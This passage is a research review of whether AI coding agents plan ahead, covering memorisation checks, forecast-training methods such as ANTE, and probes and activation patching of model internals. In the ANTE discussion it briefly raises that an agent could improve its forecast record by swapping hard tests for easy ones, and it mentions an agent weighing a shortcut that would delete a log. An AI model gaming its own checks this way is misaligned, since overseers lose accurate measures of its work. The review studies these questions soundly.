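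A more direct method is to compare an agent's code with the reference solution. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had software engineers write 284 new tasks, which include answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). The refactoring tasks are based on changes that the projects actually made, so the solutions could be in training data. For each refactoring that passed, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the lines added by the agent with those added by the original programmers. Of all the distinct lines added by either, 51% were added by both for Claude Opus 4.6, and 35% for GPT-5.4. For newly written tests, the figure was about 10%.

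Recited solutions would have produced figures close to 100%. Even the 51% doesn't necessarily come from memory, since refactoring often means moving existing lines, and two programmers who moved the same function would add many of the same lines. But this check can't detect an agent that remembers the design of a change and writes the code afresh.

### Programs built from a specification

Memory seems to help most with finding the right place in an existing repository. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) removes this step by having agents build a complete program from a written specification, starting in an empty directory without internet access. The benchmark has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, each based on a real public project. The median project has about 7,400 lines. The agent chooses the program's internal structure. Hidden tests check only the behaviour that the specification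 describes, and the agent fails the task if it fails a single test.

Thirteen models each passed between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best at 67.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.2%. Faulty tests seem to have mattered much less here than in the SWE-bench family. When Ding and colleagues had a model examine the failures in 744 attempts, it attributed at least one failure to the task in 3.9% of the attempts.

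The original projects are public, so models could have memorised them. To measure copying, Ding and colleagues split each program into tokens and collected every run of 12 consecutive tokens. If G₁₂ is the collection from the agent's program and R₁₂ the collection from the original project, then

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

Containment is the share of the agent's 12-token runs that also occur in the original. If the agent's program has 10,000 such runs and 2,000 also appear in the original, containment is 0.2. A short run may match by chance or because the language allows few ways to write something, but half of the runs should rarely match if the agent worked from a specification alone.

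Some agents did. Claude Fable 5's containment was above 50% on 30 of the 186 tasks and reached 98% on one. Claude Opus 5 went above 50% on 25 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24. These agents had no internet access, so they must have produced the code from memory, which makes it plausible that a model can store much of a whole project. Eight of the other ten models never reached 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 14%, yet it solved almost as many tasks as the top Claude models.

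Copying also did little to raise success rates. Ding and colleagues compared how each of the three Claude models did on its high-containment tasks, where it copied heavily, and on the rest. Claude Fable 5 did 0.6 percentage points worse on the high-containment tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better, and Claude Opus 5 did 9.6 points better. Claude Opus 5 had only 25 such tasks, so leaving them out would lower its overall score by little more than one point.

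This is the best evidence so far against the idea that coding agents depend on remembered code. GPT-5.6 Sol built sizeable working programs, with components that had to fit together, from a description, and hardly any of its code matched the original. The measure does not detect remembered code that an agent wrote with different names, but the gap between 14% and 98% suggests that the models differ in how much they copy.

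The evidence is weaker against a broader version of the pattern-completion reading, in which agents assemble familiar designs. Many of the tasks are well-known kinds of program, such as parsers, database tools and file converters, and a model's training data includes thousands of these. The model could have learned the usual parts of a parser and how they connect without memorizing any particular one. Using such knowledge is compatible with planning, and human programmers rely on it too. But to fit the parts to an unfamiliar specification, an agent still has to make choices in one file that suit code it hasn't yet written in another.

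The timing of the agents' reasoning is some evidence that they think about this in advance. For 11 of the 13 models, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 turns of runs that lasted dozens or hundreds of turns. Claude Fable 5's longest stretch typically came on turn 2 and contained, on average, about half of its reasoning in the run. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that the agents plan the whole repository early and then spend their time building, testing and revising. But the agents also receive the specification at the start, and a model that wrote at length about anything new would show the same early peak.

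Ding and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved more tasks with each increase from low to extra high, but raising Claude Opus 4.8 to its highest setting, above extra high, brought no further gain. The extra reasoning improved the programs, perhaps through a better initial design or perhaps through better debugging later. To find out which, someone would have to replace an agent's early design with a different workable one and see whether the program it builds changes to match.

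## Tests of what agents believe and expect

Finished code can't show whether an agent's early reasoning was a plan for the program. Researchers can get better evidence by interrupting an agent while it works, asking what it thinks the code looks like or what it expects its next command to do, and checking the answer.

These two questions test different parts of a world model. In the planner's formula, the belief bₜ describes the code as it is now, while P(o | bₜ, a) predicts the result of an action. Either part can be wrong when the other is right. When GPT-5 built its website in the wrong directory, most of its commands worked as intended, but it was mistaken about which directory it was in. An agent could also read every file correctly and still misjudge which tests an edit would break.

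### Mapping unfamiliar code

In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) tested the first part on three small Python projects, each with 27 to 30 files that pass data through a chain of processing stages. A program generated the projects, so an agent can't have memorised them, and many files have names like mod_a.py, so it can't guess much from the names. The agent gets 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a term (a search returns only locations, not code). After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent for a map of the files, the links between them and any rules the code has to obey. Drawing the map doesn't use up an action.

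About two thirds of the links are imports, lines in which one file names another that it uses. A simple program can list these, so finding them requires no understanding of the code. The rest are harder to find. One file may call a function in another, a registry may load a stage only because a configuration file lists its name, or one stage's output may feed another stage whose code doesn't name the first.

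Sapunov scored each map on precision, the share of reported links that were real, and recall, the share of real links that the agent reported. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares six models with three simple programs. The last four columns show the share of each kind of link that appeared in the final map.

| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Imports (150) | Calls (39) | Registry (19) | Data flow (16) |
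|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 69% | 15% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 56% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Program: configuration files first | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 58% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Program: random files | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 47% | 18% | 37% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
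| Program: follows imports | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 12% | 8% | 53% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 11% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Only two models beat the best program. A program that opened files at random scored 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found hardly more links than the best program but scored higher because it made almost no mistakes. Of the 74 links that can't be found by following imports, GPT-5.3-Codex found about 30, Claude about 25 and the best program 19. The program's 19 were all registry links, which it found because Sapunov had written it to read configuration files. The two models found the same links without such a rule, although their prompt included tips on exploring.

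So the better agents form a partly correct picture of a project they have never seen, including some relationships they could learn only by reading what the code does. But they missed most of the function calls, and Claude reported no data-flow links even though it had read the file that runs the stages.

Some of the low scores reflect how the agents reported their answers more than what they understood. A link counted only if the agent gave the exact file names and the right type. Of 40 wrong links from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sapunov judged that only two were invented, and in almost half the model had mixed up two types of link. Every model also scored zero on the rules hidden in the code, such as a ban on one file importing another directly, until Sapunov added definitions and worked examples to the request. With the new request and lenient matching, Claude scored 0.78 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.74.

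The same doubt applies to the most dramatic failure, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's map improved until about the ninth action and then lost 12 correct links from one request to the next. The model could have copied those links from its earlier maps, which were still in its context. Sapunov describes this as forgetting but also suggests that some models write each summary from scratch instead of updating the last one. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct link.

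Asking for maps also changed the results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 when its earlier maps stayed in its context, 0.54 when Sapunov asked for only a final map, and 0.46 when the harness collected each map and then deleted it. These scores are weak evidence that stated beliefs guide an agent's work, because a model that can see its last map can copy it into the next one. Better evidence comes from one project, where GPT-5.3-Codex opened four more stage files after a more detailed request exposed gaps in its map. A planner would do this, but it is a single case.

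An agent that plans should also be good at choosing what to read. GPT-5.3-Codex chose well, scoring 0.68 with files it picked itself and only slightly more, 0.74, with files picked by a procedure that had access to the full map. It scored 0.46 when it received the whole project at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it received the whole project (0.70) than when it explored (0.47). These figures come from one run per model on each of three projects, all with the same basic design, and the scores varied a good deal between projects.

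### Losing track of a changing world

Sapunov's projects stay the same while the agent reads them, but a coding agent also has to update its understanding of a project as its own actions change it. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied this kind of updating in three simulated worlds, where the agent had to move objects between rooms and containers, find a way through locked doors, or run software tools that depended on each other's outputs. At each step, one model call chose an action and another updated a written record of the world. The simulator tracked the true state, so Song and Cai could check the record after every action.

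Performance dropped sharply as the worlds grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every object-moving puzzle with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more, and a finer scan showed the drop at about 14. For GPT-4o mini, the drop came at about 19.

Near the drop, the record usually became inaccurate before the agent's actions went wrong. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs, the record's accuracy fell below 50% before the agent first attempted an impossible action, with a median lead of two steps. The impossible action came first in at most 3% of failed runs. On average, the record was 79% to 88% accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 37% to 46% accurate when it happened.

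A planner with a failing memory would behave this way, because it would keep choosing actions that fit its mistaken beliefs, and those actions would stop working. But a model that merely reacted to the record would have gone wrong in the same order, since the harness gave the model the record at every step. Coding agents can also reopen a file or rerun a command to check the current state, which these agents largely could not do. The result probably applies best to things that no file records, such as which fixes the agent has already ruled out.

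### Predicting what a program will do

The second part of a world model predicts consequences. Most language models learn code the way they learn any other text. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team argues that a model also needs to learn what code does when it runs, and describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model the team trained for this.

Much of the training data consists of execution traces from Python programs. A trace alternates between the line that Python is about to run and the values of the local variables. If a function receives x = 3 and its first line is y = x + 1, the trace shows x = 3, then the line, then x = 3 and y = 4. The team traced more than 120 million functions, and the model learned to continue a trace from the source code alone. It also learned to predict both the agent's commands and the computer's output in 3 million recorded runs of coding agents.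 The team kept failed runs because they also show how the environment behaves.

In one example, the finished model wrote a solution to a programming puzzle, made up test inputs, worked out the correct outputs, and compared them with what the program returned. The team had not directly trained it to do this. The example was chosen to illustrate the idea, so it is weak evidence of how often the model checks itself this way.

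Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied where the predictions go wrong. Given short Python programs and their inputs, the model predicted the output correctly 85% of the time on one benchmark and 91% on another. Text caused a large share of the errors. When Rahmani chained five simple functions, the model got every answer right for numbers, lists and five other kinds of data (10 examples of each), but only 25% right for text. Rahmani attributes this to how language models split text into tokens. The same characters can become different tokens depending on the text around them, so the model may fail to recognise a piece of text inside a longer one.

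Rahmani also tested long programs that only shuffled the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because it misquoted the next line of the program and then worked out the effect of the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps, so it was much better at working out what a line does than at keeping track of which line came next.

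That is a fairly detailed but narrow world model. The tests involve predicting the next line of a fixed program, not selecting actions. A model that can simulate a function also may not use that ability when deciding how to fix a bug. Ge and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning at the end of Code World Model's training neither rewarded nor checked the model's predictions.

### Forecasting before acting

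At each step in ANTE, Ge and colleagues' own method, the agent reasons in ordinary text, then writes its summary, its forecast and its decision to trust the forecast or abstain. It gives the command only after that. The harness runs the command, and fixed rules are applied to the result, so no second model has to judge whether the forecast was right.

The agent can forecast that a test or reproduction script will pass or fail, or mark the result "not applicable". In bug-fixing tasks, "not applicable" is always the right answer when the agent views or edits code, so when it edits a file, it forecasts only whether the edit command will run without an error. It forecasts a test result just before running the test, when it has already made the edit. This is less foresight than the date-parsing example suggests, where the agent rejects an edit before making it. The agent might reason that way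 in its ordinary text, but the rules don't cover that text.

In training, the model first imitates 12,500 successful runs by stronger models, with the actual results filled in as the forecasts. It then practises by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. Whenever the harness can read a result, training nudges the forecast towards that result.

The decision to trust has its own small reward. On a test with a clear result, trusting a correct forecast of a clean run earns 0.05, trusting a wrong forecast costs 0.0625, and abstaining costs 0.02. If the forecast is right with probability q, the expected reward for trusting is

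0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 0.56, but it beats abstaining whenever q is above 0.38, so an agent should often "trust" a forecast that is more likely wrong than right. Ge and colleagues report that the rate of trust doubled during training, which isn't surprising with such a low threshold. They also found that the remaining abstentions became concentrated on the more uncertain steps, which is better evidence that the agent learned something about its own reliability.

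Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every step in a run the same credit, based on whether the final patch passed. ANTE adjusts the credit for individual steps by comparing each step where the agent made a forecast with steps from the other attempts where it made the same forecast. It gives more credit to those followed by better-judged decisions to trust or abstain.

The trained agent can also use its forecasts to choose between actions. When it abstains or predicts a failed test, the harness has it draft three alternatives, each with a forecast. A predicted pass scores 3 points, "not applicable" scores 1 and a predicted failure scores 0, with an extra point for a predicted clean finish. The harness runs only the highest-scoring action, or the original if there is a tie.

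Here the whole system does what Carlsmith's definition describes, because it predicts what several actions would lead to and selects one by its predicted result. Ge and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can lose by relying on imperfect forecasts. If scores run from 0 to U, and δ measures how far the worst forecast is from the true probabilities (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), then the chosen action's expected score is at most

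U × √(2δ)

below that of the best candidate. Suppose the worst forecast gives a 70% chance to something that really happens 80% of the time. Then δ is about 0.026, and with U = 4 the loss is at most about 0.9 points. The limit is looser in practice because the agent states only a single guess, not probabilities.

A more basic problem with the score is that a predicted pass isn't always what a planner should want. Two different edits would both normally score 2, so on bug-fixing tasks the method can't choose between them by their effects on the tests. It also favours a test that the agent expects to pass over one that it expects to fail, even when a failure would be more informative. In a Django example, the agent had to stop a validator from accepting web addresses that contained line breaks. The harness chose to run a reproduction script based on a wrong forecast that it would pass because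 the validator already rejected such addresses. The script failed, which usefully confirmed the bug, and the agent went on to fix it.

ANTE's version for command-line tasks is closer to real planning, because the agent predicts at every step whether its current approach will pass the final hidden test. In one example, the harness selected a proper fix over a shortcut that would have deleted a log, because the agent expected only the fix to succeed.

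### What the forecasts added

Ge and colleagues trained matched agents from the same recorded runs, leaving out one part at a time. The first three result columns below show the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models of three sizes resolved, and the last shows a 9-billion-parameter model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Agent | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
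|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and commands only | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| With a running summary | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 | 20.2 |
| With summary and forecasts | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 22.5 |
| Full ANTE, with credit for individual steps | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 24.7 |
| Full ANTE, choosing among candidates | 28.6 | 48.6 | 57.8 | – |

The largest ANTE model beat the matched agent without forecasts by 6.2 percentage points. The summary accounts for 1.4 of these points, the forecasts for 1.8, and the change in how training assigned credit for the remaining 3.0. About half of the gain came from using forecasts as a training signal, which could improve an agent's habits even if the agent never consulted a forecast when choosing an action.

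Choosing among candidates added 0.6 points for the largest model and up to 2.4 for the others. The standard errors for the full ANTE agents ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 points, so chance could explain at least the smallest gain. Some of the benefit may also come from getting another draft at a difficult moment, regardless of the forecasts. Picking one of the four candidates at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra drafts.

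The largest model's forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69%. In the 12,500 training runs, the agents ran about 30,000 tests and scripts with clear results, and roughly 53% of these seem to have failed, assuming that each run's final submission counts as a predicted pass. By that estimate, an agent that always predicted "fail" would have been more accurate than the model was at first, but much less accurate than it was by the end. The model could start below 50% because "not applicable" counts as wrong when the test gives a clear result.

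The guessing rate may have shifted during training, since more tests pass when an agent writes better patches. The agent also decides which tests to run, so it can improve its record by choosing ones with predictable results. Ge and colleagues found that the length of runs held steady, so the agent wasn't adding easy tests, but it could still have replaced hard tests with easy ones.

A stronger result is that ANTE's forecasts were right 73.2% of the time about whether a run had solved its task, which is decided by tests the agent never sees. A separate 32-billion-parameter model built to judge such runs was right 58.4% of the time, or 63.2% when it could also see the reference fix. If these runs succeeded at ANTE's usual rate, always answering "solved" would have been right about 57% of the time. This agent's expectation when it submits a patch is therefore evidence of whether the patch is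 right.

With this training, the ANTE model also did better on eleven benchmarks outside coding agents' usual work, averaging 83.3% to the matched model's 77.1%. Ge and colleagues attribute this to foresight. In one example, the ANTE model traced a function again with new inputs to check its answer, while the matched model simulated it once and stopped. But the smallest gain, 1.8 points, was on predicting a program's output, and the largest, 16.7 points, was on a mathematics contest with only 30 problems. That pattern is odd if the gains came from foresight about programs, and a general habit of checking answers would explain it at least as well.

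### Unstated forecasts and idle ones

Some of this evidence fits Ge and colleagues' claim that most coding agents "never look ahead". Before reinforcement learning, a model that had learned to fix 46% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified got fewer than half of its forecasts right. In one case from that stage, it predicted that a reproduction script would fail, saw it pass, later made the same prediction from the same theory, and was wrong again. Ge and colleagues also describe a patch by an agent that made no forecasts. The patch fixed the reported Django bug but broke logins for projects with custom user accounts. Fourteen other tasks in that evaluation ended the same way.

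The claim is too strong as a general statement, though. In the run that OpenAI examined for contamination, GPT-5.2's reasoning included an unprompted prediction that the hidden tests would check a newer parameter. Claude Code and Codex also did nearly as well when Lin and colleagues stopped them from running tests, though memory may have helped. Ge and colleagues' matched agent resolved 51% of tasks without stating any forecasts, and explicit forecasts added only a few percentage points. Either this agent was already looking ahead to some extent, or these tasks don't require much looking ahead.

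An agent that states no forecast may still have one. Sapunov's models showed no knowledge of the rules in the code until the request changed, although the new request may also have prompted them to look for rules. A model might also use an expectation to choose an edit without being able to report it as "pass" or "fail", and Silva and colleagues' probes found information about future edits in a network's activations. Low accuracy on stated forecasts therefore gives only a lower bound on what an agent can foresee.

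The opposite problem is that a stated forecast may not affect what the agent does. In ANTE's published examples, the model often announces its choice before it gives its forecast, with something like "let's run the reproduction script". Writing out forecasts also made no consistent difference to how well the agents worked when Ge and colleagues tested their models after the imitation stage, with and without the instructions for stating beliefs. The largest model resolved 46.4% of tasks with the instructions and 48.8% without them, while the two smaller models did slightly better with them.

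Reinforcement learning may have changed this, since the full ANTE agents improved so much. To find out, researchers could interrupt a trained agent just after its forecast, change "pass" to "fail", and let it go on to issue its command. If its forecasts guide its actions, the agent should often reconsider, at least when the command was meant to confirm a fix. If it nearly always issued the same command, its forecasts would have little effect on its actions, even though they were accurate.

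## Evidence from inside the network

Any expectation that an agent has but doesn't write down must be somewhere in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each token, every layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers can copy this list while an agent works and test what it contains, and they can also change it and watch what the agent does.

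### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is usually a very simple formula. If h is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, a standard probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers record h at many moments and label each moment with a fact they know, such as whether the code passes its tests. They adjust w and b until p is high when the fact is true and low when it isn't, then try the probe on tasks they kept out of training. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

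A high score shows that h contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict this model's output far in advance, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed and then altered the activations of the same models as they completed rhyming couplets. They altered them by activation patching. The researchers run the model on a first line that ends in, say, "fear" and save the activations at one layer and one token position. They then run it on another first line, ending in "fright", and overwrite the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones. If the model now writes a second line that rhymes with "fear", the activations there affect the rhyme.

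In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the line break predicted the final word of the second line much better than probes at later words did. But overwriting the line break switched up to 63% of completions to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B and almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Overwriting the last word of the first line worked well in both of those models. So they carried information about the rhyme at the line break but made no detectable use of it there. The 63% is rough because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between the models is far too large to be chance.

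### The program in a coding agent's activations

Silva and colleagues ran two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as coding agents in mini-swe-agent. The models attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public set of SWE-bench Pro up to ten times each, for a total of 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. The researchers tested the program after every edit and recorded activations at every fifth token the model generated. They used probes on these activations to predict the answers to four yes-or-no questions about the program's current state. The table shows the AUC at the best of the five layers they tried.

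| Question about the current program | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it parse or compile? | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Does it pass all the benchmark's tests? | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Does it fail fewer tests than at the start? | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Does it break a test that used to pass? | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

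The scores for parsing on SWE-bench Verified are low because the code there nearly always parses, which leaves little for a probe to learn. The other scores were generally weakest in the first layer and strongest in the middle layers, so the network probably computes this information rather than just copying it from the latest word. The probes for tests also kept much of their accuracy on the benchmark they weren't trained on. For example, the Qwen3.6 probe for passing all tests scored 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified after training on SWE-bench Pro.

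The agent never sees the benchmark's tests, so a probe that accurately predicts from the agent's activations whether the code would pass them may be detecting something like the planner's belief bₜ.

However, a probe could beat 0.5 on the last three questions just by detecting whether the agent had edited the program yet. Every run begins with a program that fails the tests, and Silva and colleagues label everything the model writes before its first edit as failing. The agent also can't have broken or repaired any tests before that edit. Silva and colleagues found that their probes scored about 0.50 after training on randomly shuffled labels, but this check can't rule out the explanation, because shuffling also removes any link between the labels and whether the agent has made an edit.

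Their more surprising claim is about predicting the program's future labels. For each number of steps k from 0 to 50, they trained a separate probe on the activations at step t to predict the program's label at step t + k. The table gives approximate AUCs for Laguna-XS.2 for predicting whether the program passes all the tests.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
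| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores fall steeply for about 25 steps and then level off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues call this range the agent's latent programming horizon and interpret it as evidence that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written.

But the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. The median run contained only two edits, though the runs in this experiment all lasted at least 50 steps and may have contained more. Even if the activations carried information only about the current code, a probe aimed 25 steps ahead would beat chance, because in many cases the code would not have changed by then. Its score would also fall as k grew and more edits came in between, which is the pattern in the table. A probe would provide better evidence of foresight if, just before an edit, it could distinguish edits that would fix the bug from those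 that would not.

Silva and colleagues ran no causal test. They leave it to later work to check whether changing the activations changes the next edit.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. One agent solved one Django task in nine of ten runs and a second task in only one of ten. Suppose a predictor, without looking at the runs, gives every run of the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the harder task 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones makes 100 pairs. The failed run has the higher score in 81 pairs, the two runs tie in 18, and the successful run has the higher score in one. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.90. Within either task it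 is 0.5, because every run of that task has the same score.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained probes on Silva and colleagues' runs to predict, from the activations after one, three, five and ten turns, whether a run would end in failure. They compared failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. The AUC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they instead pooled all the Laguna-XS.2 tasks, three measures of how long the run had lasted so far predicted failure better than the best probe did. The activations did contain other information, since probes could identify the repository from them almost perfectly.

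Ruan and colleagues reported more success. Their probes predicted an agent's failure after one round of interaction, in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who cite this work, suspect that such early predictions reflect the difficulty of the task.

Predictors that read the text of a run have the same problem. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) trained such predictors on 3,492 runs by seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The predictors reached an AUC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often 16 other models failed the same task reached 0.92. Once Shi and Assunção controlled for task difficulty and model, the text of the run added nothing measurable.

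So whether a probe can predict failure is poor evidence about whether the agent is looking ahead. A probe could fail even if the agent does look ahead, because after ten turns the agent may still be searching for the right file, and with this many runs Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could have missed a true AUC as high as about 0.55. More fundamentally, a planner that foresaw that its fix would fail would choose a different one, so the failures that remain should mostly be ones it did not foresee. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failures from the text of runs by 17 models, the AUC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model and just under 0.5 for the two strongest. Better foresight in stronger models would produce this pattern, but so would many other differences between the models.

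### A small world with a useless key

When an agent makes a bad move in a real repository, researchers can't easily tell whether it had a false belief or chose badly, because nobody can calculate the best next action. They can calculate it in a small artificial world, which makes the two errors easier to tell apart. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

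Arghal and colleagues first tried to decode the model's map of the grid. They gave a small neural network the activations from just before the model started reasoning, along with the coordinates of one cell, and trained it to predict what the cell contained. It was right about 70% of the time overall and 76% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe on grids of that size. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but did not show walls clearly.

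On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. An agent that planned sensibly with an imprecise map would make mistakes like these. But some mistakes would also look correct on a map with random errors, because on open ground two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

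Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for random guessing.

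These baselines are too easy to beat. A path across a grid has straight stretches, so repeatedly guessing one direction would do much better than 0.1%. The 66% is also less impressive than it seems, because the model is almost certain of its next move by the time it finishes reasoning. The results are evidence of a rough plan for a few moves, mixed with knowledge of where the goal is.

The most revealing result came from the model's behavior on grids where Arghal and colleagues had placed a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key every time. When they removed the door, the model still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with making progress in games. If so, a familiar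 pattern can distract even an agent that can carry out a two-stage plan, and a coding agent's unnecessary reproduction tests may have a similar cause.

Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching. Patching one layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the model may store the same information in several places.

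The experiment's main contribution is its method of checking an agent's actions against its decoded beliefs, which could show whether its errors follow from what it believes. The result transfers less well to coding agents, because the whole grid was visible and every move had a known effect, neither of which holds in a repository. Arghal and colleagues avoided partly hidden grids because language models, including leading ones, did badly on them.

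### Planning a later word

Causal evidence for planning is stronger in ordinary text. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. They found that the model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, which ended in "a starving rabbit". When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

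Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a definition with two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the later word. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would count as forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" next either way.

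Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take account of the word "accountant" before writing it. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features that represented the planned word made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had got the article wrong, making those features five times stronger made "an" much more likely.

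The result for couplets was mostly negative. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme, and this also changed the wording of the line, but the new wording didn't lead up to the new rhyme. When they removed the last word and had the steered model fill it in, it produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the new wording.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion using almost the same definitions. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding a vector to the activations at the end of the first line. The vector was the difference between the average activations for lines with one rhyme and those for lines with another. After the model wrote the second line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word.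 All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which means that the rest of the line had been leading up to it. Steering towards a different rhyme worked about as well in most of the models.

The different tests may explain the disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still see the first line and was still being steered, and either could supply the rhyme whatever the second line said. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test is better at detecting a small amount of preparation. But a second line that makes one rhyme somewhat more likely is a modest kind of plan.

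Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, come closest to studying coding agents, because they looked for planning in short Python functions. They counted a model as planning if one of its features promoted a later token, and if suppressing that feature changed the next token and something in between, and removed the later token. If the feature mattered only immediately before the later token appeared, they called the behavior improvisation.

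They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B on 60 simple programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In one planning case, the model computed the nth tetrahedral number with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When they suppressed a feature for the "2" in this formula just before the model began to write it, the model switched to a recursive method and failed the tests. The model showed no sign of planning when it completed the carrot couplet.

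The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it was also preparing for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and it produced the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus sign. The model seems to have represented two candidate solutions at once, which is closer to choosing between plans than anything in the rhyming experiments. But this is only one example, and any disturbance that pushes the model to a different solution is likely to remove the later token as well, so a positive test result may not mean that the model was planning for that token.

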